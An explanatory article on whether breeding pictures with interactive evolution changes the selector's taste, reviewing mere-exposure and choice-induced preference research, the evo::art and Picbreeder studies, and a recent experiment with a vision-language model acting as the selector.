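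Repeated exposure made people like faces more in Zajonc's experiment, but a larger set of experiments found no such effect. *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults* (Chow, Rhodes and colleagues, 2022) reports four online experiments with 92 to 96 people each, about half of them aged 18 to 35 and the rest 65 or over. The researchers had hoped to help people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents before they moved. Participants saw 24 neutral faces for between a tenth of a second and one second. In three of the experiments each face appeared three, five or seven times, and in the fourth once or three times. After a questionnaire that took 5 to 10 minutes, participants rated how much they would like each of these people and 24 new ones.

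Repetition made no detectable difference to liking in either age group. The data were between 16 and 79 times more likely if repetition did nothing than if it changed liking, so they are evidence that it had no effect. The method could detect other preferences, since people generally liked younger faces more.

Chow and colleagues consider several explanations. Their participants may have been reluctant to call some strangers more likeable than others. Most participants also noticed the repeats, although earlier experiments had found an effect in people who noticed. The effect may also have shrunk over the decades as researchers tested it on broader groups. Using fewer showings than Zajonc did explains only part of the difference. If his logarithmic rule holds for faces, going from one showing to seven should produce about 60% of the gain from going from one to 25.

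Smith suspects that other failures were never published, which would mean the averages in the reviews are too high. For a search through faces or detailed pictures, it seems safest to expect that a few exact repeats will increase liking little or not at all.

### From exact repeats to variants

A search with 15 generations of 20 candidates shows the designer 300 patterns. If the program draws every generation afresh, she sees her final favourite only once before she picks it, so repeated exposure to that pattern can't have changed how much she likes it. But she might have seen dense red patterns like it 150 times, and that exposure could still have changed her liking for it if liking spreads to similar new patterns.

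Several experiments suggest that the gain in liking spreads to altered versions of what people saw. Seamon and colleagues (1997) showed people drawings of three-dimensional objects and found that the gain persisted when the objects were mirror-reversed or shown in a different size. Kramer and Parkinson (2005) found the same for faces turned to a different angle. These variants still show the same objects and faces, so they are closer to repeats than most offspring in a search would be.

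Gordon and Holyoak (1983) showed people strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letter could come after which. People then liked new strings that obeyed the rules more than strings that broke them. This is *structural generalisation*, in which liking extends to new things that are put together in the same way. A generator's outputs also share a structure. All of Dawkins's biomorphs, for example, grow from the same branching procedure, so someone who breeds them for an evening might come to like the look of biomorphs in general. Paired comparisons between biomorphs would not reveal that change, so the selector would also have to judge some pictures from a different source.

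Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) found that showing people some things repeatedly also raised their ratings of things they had not seen before, perhaps because the repetition relaxed them. The same effect may raise all the designer's scores, as a good mood would.

Experiments with prototypes are especially close to what happens in a selection loop. A prototype is the central example that a category's members vary around. In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, by Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), people studied distorted versions of a dot pattern. They later classified the undistorted pattern fastest and found it more attractive than distorted versions. People seem to respond to faces similarly. Rhodes, Halberstadt and Brajkovich (2001) found that people's liking for faces they had seen repeatedly carried over to blends of those faces.

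In Dawkins's program, the children on the screen are all small distortions of one parent, much like the dot patterns. If exposure has the same effect there, each batch should make the selector fonder of patterns close to the parent. That would slow the search in any one generation. But the parent changes with each choice, so over many generations she could come to like patterns she would not have liked at the start.

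Face aftereffects suggest another way that exposure can shift a person's standard of attractiveness. Rhodes, Jeffery and colleagues (2003), in *Fitting the Mind to the World*, had people look for several minutes at faces whose features had all been squeezed together or spread apart. Afterwards, faces slightly distorted in the same direction looked more normal and more attractive, including faces people had not seen before. A selector who breeds portraits with large eyes might likewise stop noticing that the eyes are large, and pick larger ones next. But visual aftereffects tend to fade once people look at other things, so this one could strongly influence choices during an evening's search and be gone by the following week. A later test would be needed to show whether any of the shift had lasted.

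Evidence also suggests that liking gained through exposure doesn't carry over easily to ignored items or new surroundings. Yagi and colleagues (2009) showed people overlapping red and green polygons and told them to attend to one colour. Later, people preferred the shapes they had attended to but gained no liking for those they had ignored. The designer may barely glance at half of each batch, so her 150 dense red patterns could amount to far fewer exposures. Chow and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes in the surroundings between viewing and rating eliminated the effect for faces. A pattern that the designer came to like more by seeing it in a grid might therefore lose that added appeal once it is printed on a jacket.

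None of these experiments had people breed the things they looked at, and it's unclear whether seeing 150 variants affects liking the same way as seeing one pattern 150 times. If it does, the designer is far past the point where liking usually peaks and should be sick of dense red. If the variety keeps her interested, her liking could keep rising long after an exact repeat would have bored her. Berlyne's model makes this continued rise plausible, because each variant gives her something new to discover.

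Some systems repeat exact items by carrying the chosen parent unchanged into the next generation, so that a good candidate can't be lost by accident. A favourite that survives six rounds appears at least six times, while most of its rivals appear once. With simple, unfamiliar patterns, that is enough to give the favourite a small advantage from exposure alone. Choosing it repeatedly may also change how much the selector likes it, apart from any effect of exposure.

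### Liking a picture and believing it

Repetition seems to have a more dependable effect on whether people believe a picture than on whether they like it. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, showed people genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge the credibility of some of those images along with new ones. People found the repeated images more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated, across diverse kinds of image.

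According to *Seeing Is Believing?*, Tel Aviv University's announcement of the results, people judged whether each image showed a real object or event. The effect was stronger among people who were generally more sceptical of the images. The university calls this the first demonstration of the mere-exposure effect for images, but that can only be true of credibility, because Zajonc used photographs to study liking in 1968.

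Participants in this experiment didn't rate how much they liked the pictures, so its results are not evidence that a selector will come to like the pictures she sees repeatedly. Repeated exposure could still affect a search for a realistic image. An art director who wants a portrait that passes for a photograph might accept one in round 12 partly because she has been looking at similar portraits for an hour, while someone seeing it for the first time might notice immediately that it is artificial.

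Smith also asked people whether a person or a machine had made the surrealist landscapes, which is a separate judgment from liking them. Smith had first told people that human artists made some of them, although DALL·E 2 had made them all. In the first sample, repetition made people more likely to credit a human, but this effect did not replicate in a larger sample.

### What to expect from looking alone

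These predictions don't include any additional effect of choosing. The rows about variants are the least certain because they apply findings from other settings to a search.

| What the selector sees | Expected change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same simple, unfamiliar pattern, up to about 10 or 20 times | Liking rises, fastest at the start | Zajonc; Bornstein's review |
| The same simple pattern many more times in quick succession | Liking levels off, then falls; a break may restore some of it | Montoya and colleagues for the fall; Berlyne's model for the recovery |
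| The same abstract or AI-made painting, three times | No clear change in liking; abstract paintings become less moving | Smith |
| The same face, up to seven times | Little or no change in liking | Chow and colleagues, against a rise in Zajonc with up to 25 showings |
| The same picture, if it is weak or has little in it | Liking may fall | Meskin and colleagues |
| New variants built the same way as those already seen | Liking probably rises a little, perhaps for everything the generator makes | Gordon and Holyoak |
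| New variants close to the average of recent batches | Liking probably rises a little | Winkielman and colleagues |
| Many faces exaggerated in the same direction | Similar exaggeration looks more normal and attractive, probably for a short time | Rhodes, Jeffery and colleagues |
| The same realistic image again, judged for whether it shows something real | Credibility rises; no prediction for liking | Grinfeld and colleagues |

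## Predicting what the act of choosing adds

A selector chooses among candidates as well as looking at them, and since the 1950s many psychologists have held that choosing something makes people like it more. A change in liking caused by having chosen or rejected an option is called *choice-induced preference change*. If it happens during a search, each choice could strengthen the preference that guides the next one. But the standard experiment for detecting it has a flaw that psychologists largely overlooked for half a century, and the same flaw could mislead someone trying to measure drift.

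### Rate, choose, rate again

Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) introduced the usual test, which psychologists now call the *free-choice paradigm*. Brehm told 225 female students that they were doing consumer research and would receive a product as payment. Each student rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Brehm then used her ratings to select two articles that would make the choice either close or fairly easy, told her they had been picked at random, and let her choose one. He boxed the article she chose and put it with her belongings. After reading short reports on four of the products, she rated all eight again.

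The result of interest is how far the two articles have moved apart:

spread = (change in rating of the chosen article) − (change in rating of the rejected article)

If a student rates the toaster and the lamp 6 each, takes the toaster, and later rates them 6.5 and 5.5, the spread is 1, which is the toaster's rise plus the lamp's fall. Among students who read nothing new about either item, Brehm found an average spread of 0.92 after close choices and 0.62 after easier ones, though the difference could be chance. Students who received an item as a gift, without choosing it, didn't rate it any higher afterwards, so ownership alone did not explain the gain.

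Brehm was testing his adviser Leon Festinger's *cognitive dissonance theory*, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with what they have done. Every good point of the lamp conflicts with having taken the toaster, so the student eases the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the lamp. Daryl Bem later offered a simpler explanation, *self-perception theory*, in which people infer what they like partly from their own behaviour. The student took the toaster, so she concludes that she must like it.

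### A spread with no change in preference

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that Brehm's procedure can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the designer with the book jacket rates two patterns 5 each, but her true liking is 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other, and small errors made the ratings equal. She will tend to choose the pattern she truly prefers. If she does, and then rates both accurately, its rating rises to 5.5 and the rejected pattern's falls to 4.5. The spread is 1, although her liking for both patterns has not changed.

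This happens even if she sometimes picks the worse pattern. If she picks the better one 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The false spread disappears only if her choice is unrelated to her taste.

Brehm's comparison with the gift group does not solve the problem. He excluded 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower, and whose first ratings were therefore especially likely to be misleading. He could not exclude the same kind of student from the gift group, because that group had made no choice.

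The same mistake can make it look as if rejecting something lowers its appeal. In an experiment by Egan and colleagues that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two of three equally rated items, then between the rejected item and the third. They took the rejected item only 37% of the time. The researchers had expected 50% if preferences were stable, but stable preferences would lead children to take it about a third of the time. If a child picks A over B, the possible orders of preference are ABC, ACB and CAB, and B ranks above C only in the first.

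Chen and Risen measured the false spread by having some students make their choice only after ranking the options twice. In their study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Students who chose before the second ranking moved the two prints apart by an average of 2.20 places. Those who chose after it moved them apart by 1.75 places, without knowing they would face the choice. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

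These students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they chose, so perhaps each choice mattered too little to change their preferences. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places when they chose after the first ranking and before the second, and 0.94 when they chose after both, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). On those averages, about half of what Brehm's method would have counted as preference change was not caused by choosing.

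Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose true preferences never changed. Close choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none, as dissonance theory also predicts. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from lower ratings of the rejected one. Brehm's close choices show the same pattern, with ratings falling by 0.66 for the rejected article and rising by 0.26 for the chosen one.

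Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the false spread must appear under certain general assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the proof fails in general but can be repaired in a particular case. So the false spread isn't inevitable, but the art print results are evidence that it occurs in practice.

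The designer could make the same mistake with her baseline. If she slightly underrates red patterns at the start, she will still tend to breed red ones, and her more accurate final ratings will look like drift. Averaging over many patterns, as with the 16 red ones in her baseline, reduces the problem, but comparing her ratings of one picked and one rejected candidate does not.

### Choosing without seeing the options

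Another solution is to make the choice reveal nothing about the chooser's taste. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told participants that two place names would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose the left or the right one. The screen actually flashed only strings of symbols. After each choice, it showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, with a star above the one on the side they had picked.

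People later rated the places they believed they had chosen more highly, though only by about a tenth of a point. Their ratings of the "rejected" places did not change. In two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice and people pressed a button to show which place it had picked. Ratings in these groups did not change either. This suggests that people come to like an option more because they believe they chose it, and that seeing it marked as chosen isn't enough.

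The evidence is fairly weak, because the groups were small and the holidays were hypothetical. Izuma and Murayama also note that the effect is significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Still, Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, because people could not have used their tastes to choose between strings of symbols.

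### Accepting a choice one did not make

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this *choice blindness*, and have since found it with abstract patterns, the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

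In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether accepting a swapped photograph affects what people prefer later. Forty people each chose from 15 pairs of faces, and the researchers swapped the chosen face in three of them. Participants detected at most a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. They then chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated each face on its own.

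People chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but returned to their original choice 57% of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, they rated their original choice 1.2 points above the other face in unswapped pairs and 0.2 points above it in swapped pairs. Most of that difference came from higher ratings of the face they had been led to believe they chose, while ratings of their original choice fell little. Like the blind choices, this suggests that a selector's favourites gain more than her discarded candidates lose.

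The researchers decided which choices to swap, so participants' existing tastes can't explain the overall result. When people did not notice the swap, they returned to their original choice only 44% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret because people who barely preferred one face may be both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to choose differently next time.

People also looked longer at the face they received, so Johansson and colleagues checked whether exposure could explain the change. They openly gave 20 people some of the faces those people had rejected, to look at for ten seconds. These people still returned to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for 20 others who received the rejected face as if it were their own choice.

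The experiments can't separate the effect of believing that one chose a face from the effect of explaining the choice. If explaining strengthens the preference, someone who writes a sentence about what she likes in each winner may become more attached to the winners than someone who only clicks.

Johansson and colleagues think self-perception explains their results better than dissonance does. In related eye-tracking work, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, so there was no sign that unnoticed swaps made them uncomfortable. In another standard test of dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion and then tend to agree more with what they wrote. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* questions whether that method provides robust evidence for the theory.

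### The size of the effect and how long it lasts

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) gives the latest pooled estimate. It combines 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, all designed to avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and the analysis found no evidence that unpublished failures had inflated it. Izuma and Murayama had estimated 0.26 from the four suitable studies available in 2013, and they cite an estimate of 0.61 for studies that used the flawed method.

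In Chen and Risen's second experiment, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations would be about one place in the ranking of 15 prints, counting the chosen print's rise and the rejected print's fall together. Ordinary variation between one ranking and the next could hide an effect that small in any one person.

Some experiments have found no evidence that choosing changes preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports none when researchers specifically asked people to compare the items. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) describes a large, preregistered online experiment in which people made decisions about risk for real money. The researchers controlled the early choices by making one option plainly better, and found no sign that choosing it affected later preferences. But taking the obviously better gamble tells people little about their own tastes and gives them little to regret,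 so neither theory would predict much change. *Where do our preferences come from?* (Voigt, 2022), published after Enisman and colleagues' estimate, still described the question as highly debated.

The effect seems likely to be real for matters of taste, but it's less clear how long it lasts. Only a lasting change would count as preference drift, and most experiments take the second rating in the same session as the first. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older studies with different results. Frey and colleagues found that the spread between ratings of chosen and rejected books held steady for 30 minutes. Walster had people choose between jobs and found no spread immediately, a reversal after 4 minutes (which she attributed to regret), a spread after 15 minutes, and none after 90. Both studies used the flawed method, which may have produced part of these changes.

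Sharot and other colleagues claim that the effect can last three years. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes their follow-up study, in which 39 undergraduates rated 80 holiday destinations. Izuma and Murayama are not convinced, because the control choices were made three years after the others, when people may have been choosing more or less carefully. Sharot's team also reported a significant difference between the real choices and the control on the first day, but not in the later session.

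### From one choice to dozens

The best guess is that after a single pick, the designer will like the chosen pattern slightly more and the patterns she passed over about as much as before. The blind choices suggest a gain of about a tenth of a point out of six. The swapped faces suggest a larger gain. If believing that one chose a face raises its rating as much in unswapped pairs as in swapped ones, that belief accounts for half of the one-point difference between them, or about half a point out of ten. This estimate is probably high for a click, because the people choosing faces had also explained their choices.

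This small gain could grow or disappear over the course of a search. In most of these experiments, picking one face or destination did not determine the next pair. In a selection loop, the system generates the next candidates from the designer's pick, and she may never see the pick again. The gain therefore matters to the search only if some of it carries over to the candidates descended from that pick.

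Suppose each pick adds g points to her liking for the chosen pattern, and a fraction t of that extends to the whole family of dense red patterns. Between one pick and the next, a fraction r of the family's accumulated gain survives. After n picks from the family, its total gain is

gt(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = gt(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), if r is less than 1

As a made-up example, suppose g is 0.2 points out of 10 and t is one half. After 15 picks, the family has gained about 0.8 points if 90% of the gain survives each round, but only 0.2 if half of it does. If nothing fades, the gain is 1.5 points, and if none of it carries over to the descendants, the gain is zero. No experiment described here measured t or r for bred patterns. The formula also assumes that every pick adds the same amount. If the designer is inferring her taste from her own behaviour, later picks should add less, because by then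 she already thinks of herself as someone who likes red.

The effect of choosing also depends on the options. If a screen shows both pale and red patterns, picking a red one could teach her that she prefers red. By generation 12 every pattern may be red, so she can choose only between kinds of red. Those choices are unlikely to strengthen her preference for red over pale, unless she looks back over the whole search and concludes that she has been choosing red all along. So choosing probably changes her taste for colour most in the early rounds, while both colours are still on the screen.

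The similarity of siblings may weaken the effect further. Brehm argued that choosing between two similar things creates little dissonance, because giving one up means losing almost nothing. He had accidentally offered 30 of his students similar articles, such as the toaster and a sandwich grill. Of the 11 whose choice was close, only 3 (27%) then widened the gap between their ratings in favour of the article they chose, compared with 59% of students who had a close choice between dissimilar articles. The difference could be due to chance, because the group was so small, and Chen and Risen's objection also applies to it. But if Brehm was right, picking one of twenty nearly identical offspring should change the designer's taste less than picking between two holiday destinations.

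There is some evidence about long runs of choices, though not linked ones. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people made a series of choices between snacks, and some pairs appeared twice. The more trials there were between the two appearances, the less often people chose the same snack. Their preferences seem to have shifted during the session, although hunger or boredom could have contributed as well as the choices themselves. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* provides evidence that repeating a choice biases later ones. This is most relevant to systems that carry the parent unchanged into the next generation, because the designer can then pick exactly the same pattern round after round.

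When choices are linked, an accidental choice can also become a preference. Johansson and colleagues suggest that someone who prefers one option but happens to pick another may come to like what they picked. The designer's accidental click on red in generation 6 could have this effect because the red pattern's offspring then fill her screen, much as if someone had handed her the wrong photograph and asked why she liked it. If she doesn't notice the mistake, she may take the red screen as a sign of her own taste and deliberately pick the best of the reds.

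## Reading the evidence from interactive evolution

If an accidental click on red can grow into a preference for red, people who breed pictures should sometimes acquire new preferences from the search itself. Many writers on interactive evolution say that a selector's standards change during a search. Some only mention it in passing, some build it into simulations, and a few have records of real choices that might show it. A controlled test would have people judge the same pictures before and after a search, and compare them with people who saw the same candidates without choosing. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although the literature is scattered and one would be easy to miss.

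### Remarks about changing standards

In *Aesthetic Selection*, Ray (1997) describes the selection criteria in Sims's picture-breeding system as "whimsical" and says they change in each generation as the program offers new arrays of choices. Ray gives no data, and the remark could also mean that the selector's taste stays the same and the choices change because the pictures do. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also assumes that a selector's criteria will probably change during a search, because people bring such broad experience to it.

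Machado (2017) claims in *Survival of the Beautiful* that people who breed images by hand tend to value novelty over quality because they see only a small part of what the system can make, and that the images eventually get worse as a result. Machado doesn't cite measurements for this. If it's true, many apparent changes of taste may just be a wish for variety, as the designer's switch to red might have been. Showing the selector her abandoned pictures a week later would help to test this. If she only wanted variety, she should then prefer some of them to the one she stopped on.

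Engineers expect preferences to change for a different reason. Parmee (2002), in *Improving problem definition through interactive evolutionary computation*, argues that designers start with a poorly defined problem and revise their objectives and constraints after seeing what is possible. His examples include cooling systems for gas turbine blades, but he explains the idea with a family looking for a house in a new city. They begin with a maximum price, a number of bedrooms and a favourite district. After some visits, they become more flexible about the maximum price, and a district they had dismissed starts to look attractive. They may end up with a house in an ideal location that has no guest bedroom and a much smaller garden.

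The family's requirements have changed, but their preferences may not have. Perhaps they would always have given up a guest bedroom for that location, but had never had to make that choice. In that case, they would have chosen the same house on the first day if an agent had shown it to them, and their original list was a poor summary of what they wanted. Or perhaps twenty visits to houses with small gardens made a small garden seem normal, which would be closer to preference drift. Parmee's story is an illustration, so it can't show which of these usually happens.

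Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, likewise write that exposure to many solutions lets people change their original requirements. Their experiments, however, use a simulated selector whose goal is to get as many 1s as possible in a string of 100 binary digits. They add noise that makes some of its picks contradict earlier ones, but the goal stays the same.

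### Simulated drift and a changing set of weights

Other researchers do allow for changing preferences. Hao, Liu and Kong (2012), in *Gradual Drifting of the User's Preference in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, point out that if a selector's preference drifts, her earlier scores no longer describe what she wants. They define gradual drift, propose ways to keep using the old scores without misleading the search, and report that these methods work well in experiments. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) tests several drift scenarios in searches with more than one objective. A method's success at handling drift doesn't show how often people's preferences drift, or how far.

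Observations of real selectors are harder to interpret. In *Elegant Object-oriented Software Design via Interactive, Evolutionary Computation* (2012), software designers rated candidate designs, and the generator used the ratings to adjust the weights of several measures of elegance. In a typical session, the weights changed slowly from about generation 50 until the designer stopped, because the average rating was changing slowly. But the designers kept rating new designs, so a change in the ratings could reflect better designs, a change in taste, or both. One participant also felt at times that they were trying to "encourage" the program by rewarding it. Some ratings may therefore have been attempts to steer the generator, which would make them a poor guide to how much the person liked the designs.

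### How consistent were the users of evo::art?

Ekárt, Jóo and colleagues (2012) studied selectors' consistency in the most detail, in *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art*. They put a picture-breeding program called evo::art on the web, and 137 people used it for 498 sessions. Most people did one or two sessions, but four did 39, 53, 69 and 86, which is about half the total. Averages over sessions would therefore heavily reflect those four people's choices.

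Each session began with 16 random pictures, and the user picked the best two. Both went into the next generation unchanged, along with 13 of their offspring and one new random picture. After at least 25 generations, the user could switch to automatic evolution, in which the program picked the pictures for 16 generations using a model of the user's earlier choices. The user then rated the program's best picture on a five-point scale.

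All the pictures were in shades of grey. In earlier experiments with colour, people struggled to choose between pictures with good colours and pictures with good shapes, and some switched back and forth. Someone reading a log of those sessions might think people's tastes kept changing, even if they had wanted both all along.

To model people's choices, the program calculated four aesthetic measures for each picture:

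- **R** is high when changes in brightness across the picture follow a bell curve, as they do in many works of fine art.
- **MC** divides the complexity of the picture by the complexity of the formula that draws it, judging both by how little a computer can compress them.
- **BZ** divides the variety of brightness levels in the picture by the length of its compressed formula.
- **S** compares the average variety within the picture's four quarters with the variety in the whole picture.

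The program analyzed these measures two at a time, giving six pairs. One picture *dominates* another on a pair if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. A user "followed" a pair in a generation if none of their previous picks dominated their new ones on that pair. The program treated the pair a user followed most often as that user's main pattern.

Ekárt and colleagues report that users followed their main pattern over 79% of the time, which they consider consistent. The figure first appears in their analysis of four sessions, so it may not cover all 137 users. They also don't report how often someone clicking at random would follow a pattern.

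A rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose the pictures are unrelated and the two measures are independent. Let a be the chance that a random earlier pick beats the new one on the first measure, and b the chance that it does so on the second. One earlier pick dominates the new one with probability ab, so two earlier picks both fail to dominate it with probability (1 − ab)². Averaged over all possible new picks, this is

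1 − 2 × 1/4 + 1/9 ≈ 0.61

So a random pick would count as following any given pair about 61% of the time. Offspring resemble their parents and the measures overlap, so the true chance rate could be quite different. But in the four sessions, users followed even their least favoured pair 55 to 69% of the time, and their most favoured 81 to 86%. Picking out the most favoured of six pairs afterwards also inflates its percentage. Users were probably more consistent than if they had clicked at random, but by less than one would think from the 79% figure.

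A user could be perfectly consistent on this test and still drift a long way. As a made-up example, suppose she starts with pictures that score 0.9 on R and 0.1 on BZ. In each generation she picks pictures with a slightly lower R and a slightly higher BZ, and after 25 generations her picks score 0.15 on R and 0.85 on BZ. No earlier pick dominates a new one, because each new one scores higher on BZ. The test therefore counts her as following the pair 100% of the time, although her final picks are nearly the opposite of her first ones. It misses the drift because it allows one measure to rise at the other's expense, and because it compares each generation only with the one before.

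It would also miss a change in any feature that the four measures ignore. In the automatic phase of the experiment, for example, very few users were really satisfied with the pictures the program bred for them, mainly because many contained random noise. The noise scored very highly on the measures, so the program kept selecting it. It appeared in only 40 of the pictures that people bred themselves but 320 times in the automatic ones. As Ekárt and colleagues note, people could avoid noise and still seem to follow a consistent pattern. Measures that can miss such a strong dislike can also miss a newly acquired liking. When the researchers removed the noise and ran 24 more sessions, the ratings were spread around the middle of the scale.

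Ekárt and colleagues acknowledge that users may change their minds during a session. They think longer observation and better measures would be needed to see clear changes, since very few users went beyond 40 generations. But longer sessions would also tire users more.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov followed four people as they bred colour pictures. The MC scores of the computer scientists' pictures clearly rose over the session, while those of the graphic designers' pictures showed no clear trend. The computer scientists may have come to like pictures with higher MC scores, but they could equally have liked such pictures from the start and taken a while to breed them.

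### An alien face becomes a car

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let people continue breeding one another's pictures. Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions that turns the position of every pixel into a shade or colour (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Mutations can add functions and connections, so pictures can become more complex over time. Users published the pictures they liked, and anyone could start a new search from one of them, which the site called branching.

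By August 2010, people had made more than 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 pictures, 88% of which branched from an earlier one. The average published picture took 20 generations in its final session and about 151 including its ancestors. Branching therefore allowed much longer searches without exhausting any one person.

The site's best-known story is about one of its creators, the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, he began breeding from a picture that looked something like an alien face. By chance, the round eyes moved lower and started to look like wheels, and he went on to breed a sports car. He later reflected that he might never have got a car if he had set out to make one.

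Stanley's goal clearly changed, but his taste may not have. A selector's goal is what they are trying to make at the moment, and their taste is how much they would like a given picture. Stanley's taste changed only if he would have liked the same car less had he seen it before he started. He pursued the car as soon as he noticed the wheels, which suggests that he was ready to like it. As with Dawkins's insects, though, nobody knows whether the search also made the result more attractive to him.

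Longer family trees are even less informative about individual taste. One that Secretan and colleagues show involved 30 users. If one person breeds faces and the next turns a face into a landscape, the subject of the images changes even if neither person's taste has.

The published pictures also give a one-sided view of who was satisfied. Secretan and colleagues' statistics leave out searches that people abandoned, for example because they disliked the outcome. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, write that users who arrived with a specific goal often found Picbreeder frustrating. If those users gave up more often, the archive would overrepresent people who had no goal or were willing to change it. Anyone studying the archive could then overestimate how easily selectors adapt.

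Secretan and colleagues expect pictures to "become more compelling to the user" as a search goes on, even for someone with no goal. But the correlation between a picture's total generations and its average rating by the wider community was only 0.088, so people who had not bred the pictures hardly preferred the ones with longer histories. This would make sense if breeders grow fonder of their own pictures than other people do, but breeders may have had unusual tastes to begin with. It would be much more informative to have each breeder and a stranger rate the breeder's final picture both before and after the search.

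### Trying to breed the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when a search has a fixed target. They took six pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder and tried to breed each one again with the same kind of network and the same mutation method. A formula replaced the human selector, scoring candidates by how closely their shades, and the changes in shade between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They made 20 attempts at each picture, running each attempt for up to 30,000 generations with 150 candidates per generation, compared with 15 on Picbreeder.

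| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The only successful attempt at the eye took 4,840 generations. Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by looking at the ancestors of the original pictures. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that rewards likeness to a skull scores these pictures low and discards them, even though they led to the skull. They think a better measure of likeness would not help much, because the early pictures don't look like the target.

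This is good evidence that the people who bred the skull were not consistently picking whatever looked most like a skull. It doesn't show that their preferences changed along the way, because many fixed preferences don't involve a particular target picture. For example, someone who always likes bold, symmetrical shapes could pick a crescent, then a doughnut, then a skull, each because it was the boldest shape on offer.

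A search can keep changing direction under a fixed selection rule. Quanta Magazine describes how Stanley and his student Joel Lehman evolved programs to steer simulated robots through a maze. When they selected the robots that ended up closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 searches produced one that got out. When they ignored the exit and selected the robots that behaved most differently from the others, 39 of 40 succeeded. They called this fixed rule novelty search, and the behaviour it favoured kept changing as the search went on. Similarly, a Picbreeder user's choices could keep changing even if the user always preferred unfamiliar images.

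### A language model as the selector

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which a vision-language model, a program that takes in both images and text, replaced people as the selector. In each session, the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) picked parents from 15 candidates in each of 20 generations, then published one picture to an archive from which later sessions could branch. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment six times.

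The researchers varied how many earlier steps of the session the model could see when it made each choice. To measure the variety of each resulting archive, they placed its pictures in a mathematical space where similar pictures lie close together. They then calculated how large circles around 100 representative pictures had to be to cover the rest, so a higher score means more variety. The score was 0.53 when the model saw no earlier steps, 0.61 with one, 0.58 with two and 0.51 with ten. The human archive scored 0.68.

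With ten steps of memory, several archives filled with nearly photographic pictures of soda can tops, which rarely appeared at the other settings. Earle and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen into "auto-sycophantic loops", in which its past choices reinforced its objectives. If so, it behaved much like the designer who takes a screen full of red patterns as a sign that she likes red.

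However, the model may have favoured soda cans from the start. To rate the archive, the researchers used fresh copies of the model that had no memory of the breeding. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, lists top-rated pictures from one run with ten steps of memory, and all of them are can lids with an average rating of 5 out of 5. This is what we would expect if longer memory mainly helped the selector reach something the model already rated highly. The comparison is imperfect, because the fresh copies saw the cans among other pictures from an archive that was already full of cans.

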